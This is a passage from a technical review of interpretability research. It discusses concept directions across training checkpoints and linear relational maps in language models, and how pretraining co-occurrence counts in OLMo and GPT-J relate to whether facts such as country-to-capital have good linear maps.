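Reblitz-Richardson treats the six directions as six different concepts that share a moral component. One can equally treat them as a single contrast between moral and neutral, measured in six contexts. The mean cosine is then similar to the measure that Yang and colleagues call abstraction, and it rises early, peaks and slowly declines, as they predict for simple networks. In the finished model, the mean over the same layers is about 0.26, so the decline seems to have continued. The cosine also came close to its peak while the probes were still improving.

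This is encouraging for the theory, but it's one model and the fall from 0.34 to 0.29 is small. The measured directions are also noisy, because each probe fits 2,049 numbers to only 64 training sentences. Noise makes directions look less parallel than they are. If each measured direction had a cosine of 0.8 with the true one and the errors were independent, the measured cosine between two areas would be only 0.64 times the true value. So part of the early rise could come from the directions becoming easier to estimate.

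A sudden turn in a concept direction can come from the probe alone, even when the probe's accuracy looks smooth. In an earlier version of the measurement, the random seed for training the probes wasn't fixed, and the run had stopped and resumed several times. The mean cosine jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38, with spikes at steps that were multiples of 5,000. These jumps disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson fixed the seed, although the accuracy curve was the same in both versions.

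The choice of neutral sentences matters just as much. The directions for six unrelated contrasts, including tense, number and sentiment, had a mean cosine of 0.013 in the finished model when each contrast had its own matched counterparts. When six non-moral directions used the same 40 neutral sentences, the mean rose to 0.53, because every direction then contained the same step away from those sentences. The moral directions used matched counterparts, so a shared step of this kind doesn't explain their cosine of 0.26. But moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and the study didn't test whether emotional sentences without moral content would share the same direction.

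### Related measures that leave the gap open

*Capsule Lens*, by Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), summarizes each concept by the average direction of its examples and tracks how far this direction rotates between checkpoints. It covers the pretraining of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and later reinforcement learning in other models, but not the pretraining of a language model. As with token embeddings, all the directions could rotate together without changing the parallel structure.

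*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) measures whether the differences between concepts keep their direction, but it varies the prompt instead of the training. The average parallelism score, measured against a prompt with 120 examples, rose from 0.84 with one example to 0.97 with 24. A comparison across checkpoints would therefore have to use the same prompts throughout. Early checkpoints may also make less use of the examples in a prompt, which could lower their score even if the differences between words were already parallel in ordinary text.

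The hidden space as a whole also changes during training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured how evenly hidden vectors spread over the available directions in checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia, and found three phases that appear at different depths of the network. When the vectors concentrate in fewer directions, even cosines between unrelated difference vectors can grow, so a study of parallel structure would need the shuffled-pair comparison at every checkpoint.

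## Checkpoints: factual relations and how often the training data mention them

In Pythia's token embeddings, the most frequent words reached their final arrangement first. Relations between words might also form earlier if the training text mentions them more often. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested this for factual relations such as country to capital. For each checkpoint, they counted how often subjects and objects, such as *France* and *Paris*, had appeared together in the text used to train a model up to that point. They also measured how well a single linear map could turn the model's representation of any country into that of its capital. Such a map is more flexible than a concept direction because it can shift each country's representation by a different vector.

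### Fitting a map from country to capital

The method comes from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023). Suppose a model's prompt gives a few examples of countries and their capitals, then ends with "The capital of France is". Let s be the hidden vector at the last token of *France* in a middle layer. Let o be the last-layer vector at the end of the prompt, which the model compares with its unembeddings to predict *Paris*. The layers in between compute o from s by some nonlinear function F.

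Close to any one country s₀, this function is nearly linear:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J (s − s₀)

Here J is the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each coordinate of o changes when each coordinate of s changes slightly. An approximation made at Japan works for France only if F does not bend much between them. Hernandez and colleagues average over eight example countries:

W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢ sᵢ

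For any other country, the map then predicts o ≈ βWs + b. The factor β compensates for W underestimating how much o changes between countries. Hernandez and colleagues used 2.25 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, while Merullo and colleagues chose a separate β for each relation.

*Faithfulness* is the share of new countries for which the map and the model give the same top token, even if that token is wrong. If the model's top token for the capital of Australia is *Sydney*, the map has to produce *Sydney* too. This makes faithfulness unreliable early in training. If a model answered every question with *the*, a map that ignored the country could have a faithfulness of 100%.

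*Causality* uses the map in reverse. To make the model answer *Tokyo* when asked about France, one computes

Δs = W⁻¹ (o for Japan − o for France)

and adds it to the vector for *France* in the middle layer. The remaining layers then run as usual. In practice, the inverse uses only the strongest directions of W, because the weak ones would swamp the result. Hernandez and colleagues count the edit as a success only if *Tokyo* becomes the top prediction. Merullo and colleagues use a more lenient version as their main score, and prefer it to faithfulness because a model that always gives the same answer cannot inflate it.

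Hernandez and colleagues tested linear maps for 47 relations. In GPT-J, faithfulness, or how often the map reproduced the model's answers, exceeded 60% for almost half of them. For companies and their chief executives it never exceeded 6%, although GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies. A model can therefore answer correctly about a relation without a linear map that reproduces its answers.

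### Counting mentions up to a checkpoint

Merullo and colleagues studied 24 factual relations to find out why some have such a map and others do not. Some concern countries (capital, language, currency), and others concern people (a musician's instrument, a person's mother), companies, stars or superheroes. The researchers dropped the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of its answers were *Antarctica*.

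They fitted the maps at eight checkpoints of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, ranging from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. Because OLMo's training data are public, they could rebuild the batches in the original order. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, whether or not the text stated the fact. For example, an advertisement for flights from Paris to the south of France would count as a co-occurrence of "Paris" and "France".

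For GPT-J, only the finished model and counts of whole documents were available. On OLMo's data, the two ways of counting had a correlation of 0.99, though counting whole documents gave slightly higher numbers.

### Correlations and thresholds

In OLMo-7B, causality correlated with the logarithm of a relation's average co-occurrence count (0.82). The correlations in the OLMo models were lower for the frequency of subjects alone (0.66) and of objects alone (0.59). For eight commonsense relations, such as fruits and their colours, the correlation with co-occurrence was only 0.42. Merullo and colleagues caution that co-occurrence is a less accurate measure of how often a text expresses commonsense relations.

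They also looked for the average count above which relations had a mean causality of more than 0.9:

| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,447 |

The smaller OLMo model needed 2.2 times as many co-occurrences as the larger one. This suggests that larger models need fewer, but Merullo and colleagues say three models are too few to draw a conclusion. GPT-J also differs from OLMo in its training text. Counting whole documents would have raised GPT-J's threshold, so it does not explain why that threshold is lower.

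Even if causality rose smoothly with the count, its mean would exceed 0.9 above some count, so the threshold need not reflect a sudden change. A good linear map is very likely at the threshold, but some relations also had one at lower counts.

### The same count early and late in training

The threshold was about the same at every stage of training that Merullo and colleagues examined. At 41 billion tokens, relations with enough co-occurrences were already very likely to have a good map. If co-occurrences are spread evenly through the text, a relation with 2,000 of them at that point would have about 100,000 after 2 trillion tokens. A rarer relation would reach 2,000 much later, when the model was better overall. Relations still need about as many co-occurrences at this later stage, which suggests that exposure to the facts matters more than the model's general ability.

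The first checkpoint is too late to show how the maps of the most frequent relations formed. In Pythia, similarities between words had almost stopped changing by 21 billion tokens. The evidence on timing also comes from two models in the same family, because the study includes no earlier checkpoints of GPT-J.

Linear maps and correct answers mostly developed together. By the end of training, causality and accuracy (with five examples in the prompt) differed by 11 percentage points on average. In some cases the map came first. At one checkpoint, the relation between foods and their countries had a causality of 65% but an accuracy of only 42%, and the gap closed with more training. For stars and their constellations, accuracy was ahead instead. OLMo-7B answered 84% of these questions correctly, but causality was 44%, and the average pair had co-occurred only about 21 times in the training data.

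### Estimating word counts from the maps

If frequent facts have better linear maps, the quality of a map should help predict how often terms occur in the training data. To test this, Merullo and colleagues trained a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate how often a term occurs. Its inputs were faithfulness and causality scores and the probability the language model gave to the correct answer. They always tested it on a relation left out of its training.

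For objects, about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. The mean error was 2.1 in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 8. It was 4.2, or a factor of about 67, with only the model's accuracy and probabilities as inputs. Co-occurrence counts best predict whether a relation has a linear map, but they were harder to estimate for a single pair. The estimates were hardly better than always guessing the average. Their mean error was 1.9 with the map scores and 2.3 without them.

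The more practical use would be to estimate what is in a training set that a developer has kept secret. Merullo and colleagues simulated this by fitting the forest on one model and applying it to the other. The table gives the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value.

| Quantity and test model | With map scores | Without map scores | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
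| Objects, OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Co-occurrences, GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Co-occurrences, OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The map scores clearly helped only for objects in GPT-J. Individual estimates could be far off. For example, Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

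### Whether more mentions would create the map

Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because they lacked the resources to pretrain models again on altered text. Frequent relations differ from rare ones in more than frequency. There are at most about two hundred countries, nearly all well known, while the questions about mothers and chief executives have hundreds of different answers, many of them obscure.

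In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) compared frequency with a rival explanation in OLMo 3 7B. They proposed that a linear map works when the model already associates the subject with the answer, even if the prompt doesn't specify the relation. To measure this for France without using any information about capitals, they gave the model the neutral prompt "France is known for" and used the same prompt for several other countries. For each of the other countries, they subtracted its vector from the vector for *France* and multiplied the difference by the Jacobian at that country. They then averaged the results and checked how high *Paris* ranked among all tokens.

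| Predictor of faithfulness across 28 relations | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Documents that mention the subject | 0.14 |
| Documents that mention both subject and object | 0.46 |
| Documents that mention the object | 0.57 |
| Rank of the answer under the neutral prompt | 0.74 |

Frequency was a much weaker predictor here than in the earlier study, but the two results are not directly comparable. Rohweder and colleagues scored faithfulness instead of causality, studied one finished model and counted exact names in whole documents. The better predictor also doesn't rule out an effect of frequency, because repeated mentions of Paris alongside France may be what makes the model associate the two under a neutral prompt.

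The number of possible answers also affects the scores. A map from first names to genders can succeed by choosing between two words. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to where they studied began with the token *University*. Both scores are based only on the first token, so a map can get credit without identifying the university. With so few relations, one such flaw can change the conclusion. Two relations whose answers are years initially had a faithfulness of 100% because both the map and the model produced a space. Leaving this error in would have reduced the correlation from 0.74 to 0.42.

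A poor score may also result from the fitting method. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) call the Jacobian approximation crude. Using a different probe, they found that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the question.

Another possibility is that the model learns the facts because they are mentioned often, and that a linear map forms once it has learned them. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall in an OLMo model after 1.7 trillion tokens. But *LMEnt* (2025) concludes that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets, and that when a fact enters training may also matter.

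Linearity seems to be more than a by-product of recall. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), when a relation was linearly readable in a pretrained model, new relations derived from it generalized better after further training. In 11 models, the correlation between linearity and generalization remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for recall, the numbers of answers and subjects, and the frequency of the subjects. These controls did not include how often subjects and objects co-occur.

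Only changing the training data can show whether mentions cause the linear map. *Rewriting History* (2025) made such changes for 12 relations. To suppress learning of a fact, it replaced documents that mentioned both the subject and the object or, in a stronger version, either one. To promote learning, it moved documents that mentioned both into an earlier batch, where they replaced 1.3% to 9.9% of the documents. The paper studies how well models learn facts. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have changed the number of mentions and then measured the linear map.

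Stars and constellations would make a good test case, because OLMo-7B gives the right constellation for most stars but lacks a good map from one to the other. Researchers could resume training from a checkpoint with enough added text to raise the average pair from 21 co-occurrences to several thousand, and compare the result with a run that received the same amount of unrelated text. The outcome is hard to predict, because a relation can draw on much more of the text than the sentences that mention both words. When Chiang and colleagues removed every sentence containing a matching country and capital, word embeddings kept most of their accuracy on analogies between countries and capitals.

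### A linear map is not a parallel step

Parallel differences would mean that the same vector b leads from every country to its capital, so that o = s + b. In a general linear map, the step is

o − s = (W − I)s + b

where I is the table that leaves every vector unchanged. The step therefore depends on the country unless W equals I. An invented map that turns every vector by 90 degrees, with b = 0, shows how large the difference can be:

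| Country | Position | Capital's position | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| Japan | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | (−2, −2) |
| Peru | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (2, −2) |

This map would have perfect faithfulness and causality, yet the steps for France and Japan are perpendicular, and those for France and Peru point in opposite directions. A linear map does preserve parallel structure among the subjects. If two pairs of countries have the same difference vector, so do the corresponding pairs of capitals.

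Hernandez and colleagues tested the constant step directly, estimating b as the average of o − s over the examples. It was less faithful than the full map for all four kinds of relation they studied. The test is demanding because s comes from a middle layer and o from the last one. Word pairs can have parallel differences within one layer even if no constant step connects the two layers. The full map also did much worse when it started from the subject's token embedding, so the thresholds apply to hidden vectors, not to the embeddings in which analogies are usually tested.

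*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) suggests how linear maps can arise without constant steps. In its small, controlled models, the trained embedding of a subject was a sum of parts, one for each attribute, and a separate linear map for each relation could read out the matching part almost perfectly. If the vector for *France* likewise contains one part for its capital and another for its language, a map can pick out the capital part and turn it into *Paris*. The rest of the vector would make the step from *France* to *Paris* different from the step for any other country.

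A constant step may still distinguish between two questions about the same country. Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia, and fitted one map for each question. The map for capitals was right for 12 of them. It still gave 12 correct capitals when they kept its constant step b but replaced its W with the one from the map for largest cities. Using b alone gave none. When the map for largest cities kept its b but took W from the map for capitals, its correct answers fell from 12 to 8.

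If the two maps had exactly the same W, changing the question from largest city to capital would add the same vector to the output for every country, even though the steps from countries to capitals are not parallel. Many top answers stay the same after the exchange, but W could still differ between the maps. Measuring the cosines between different countries' output changes at successive checkpoints would show whether the shared step exists and when it forms.
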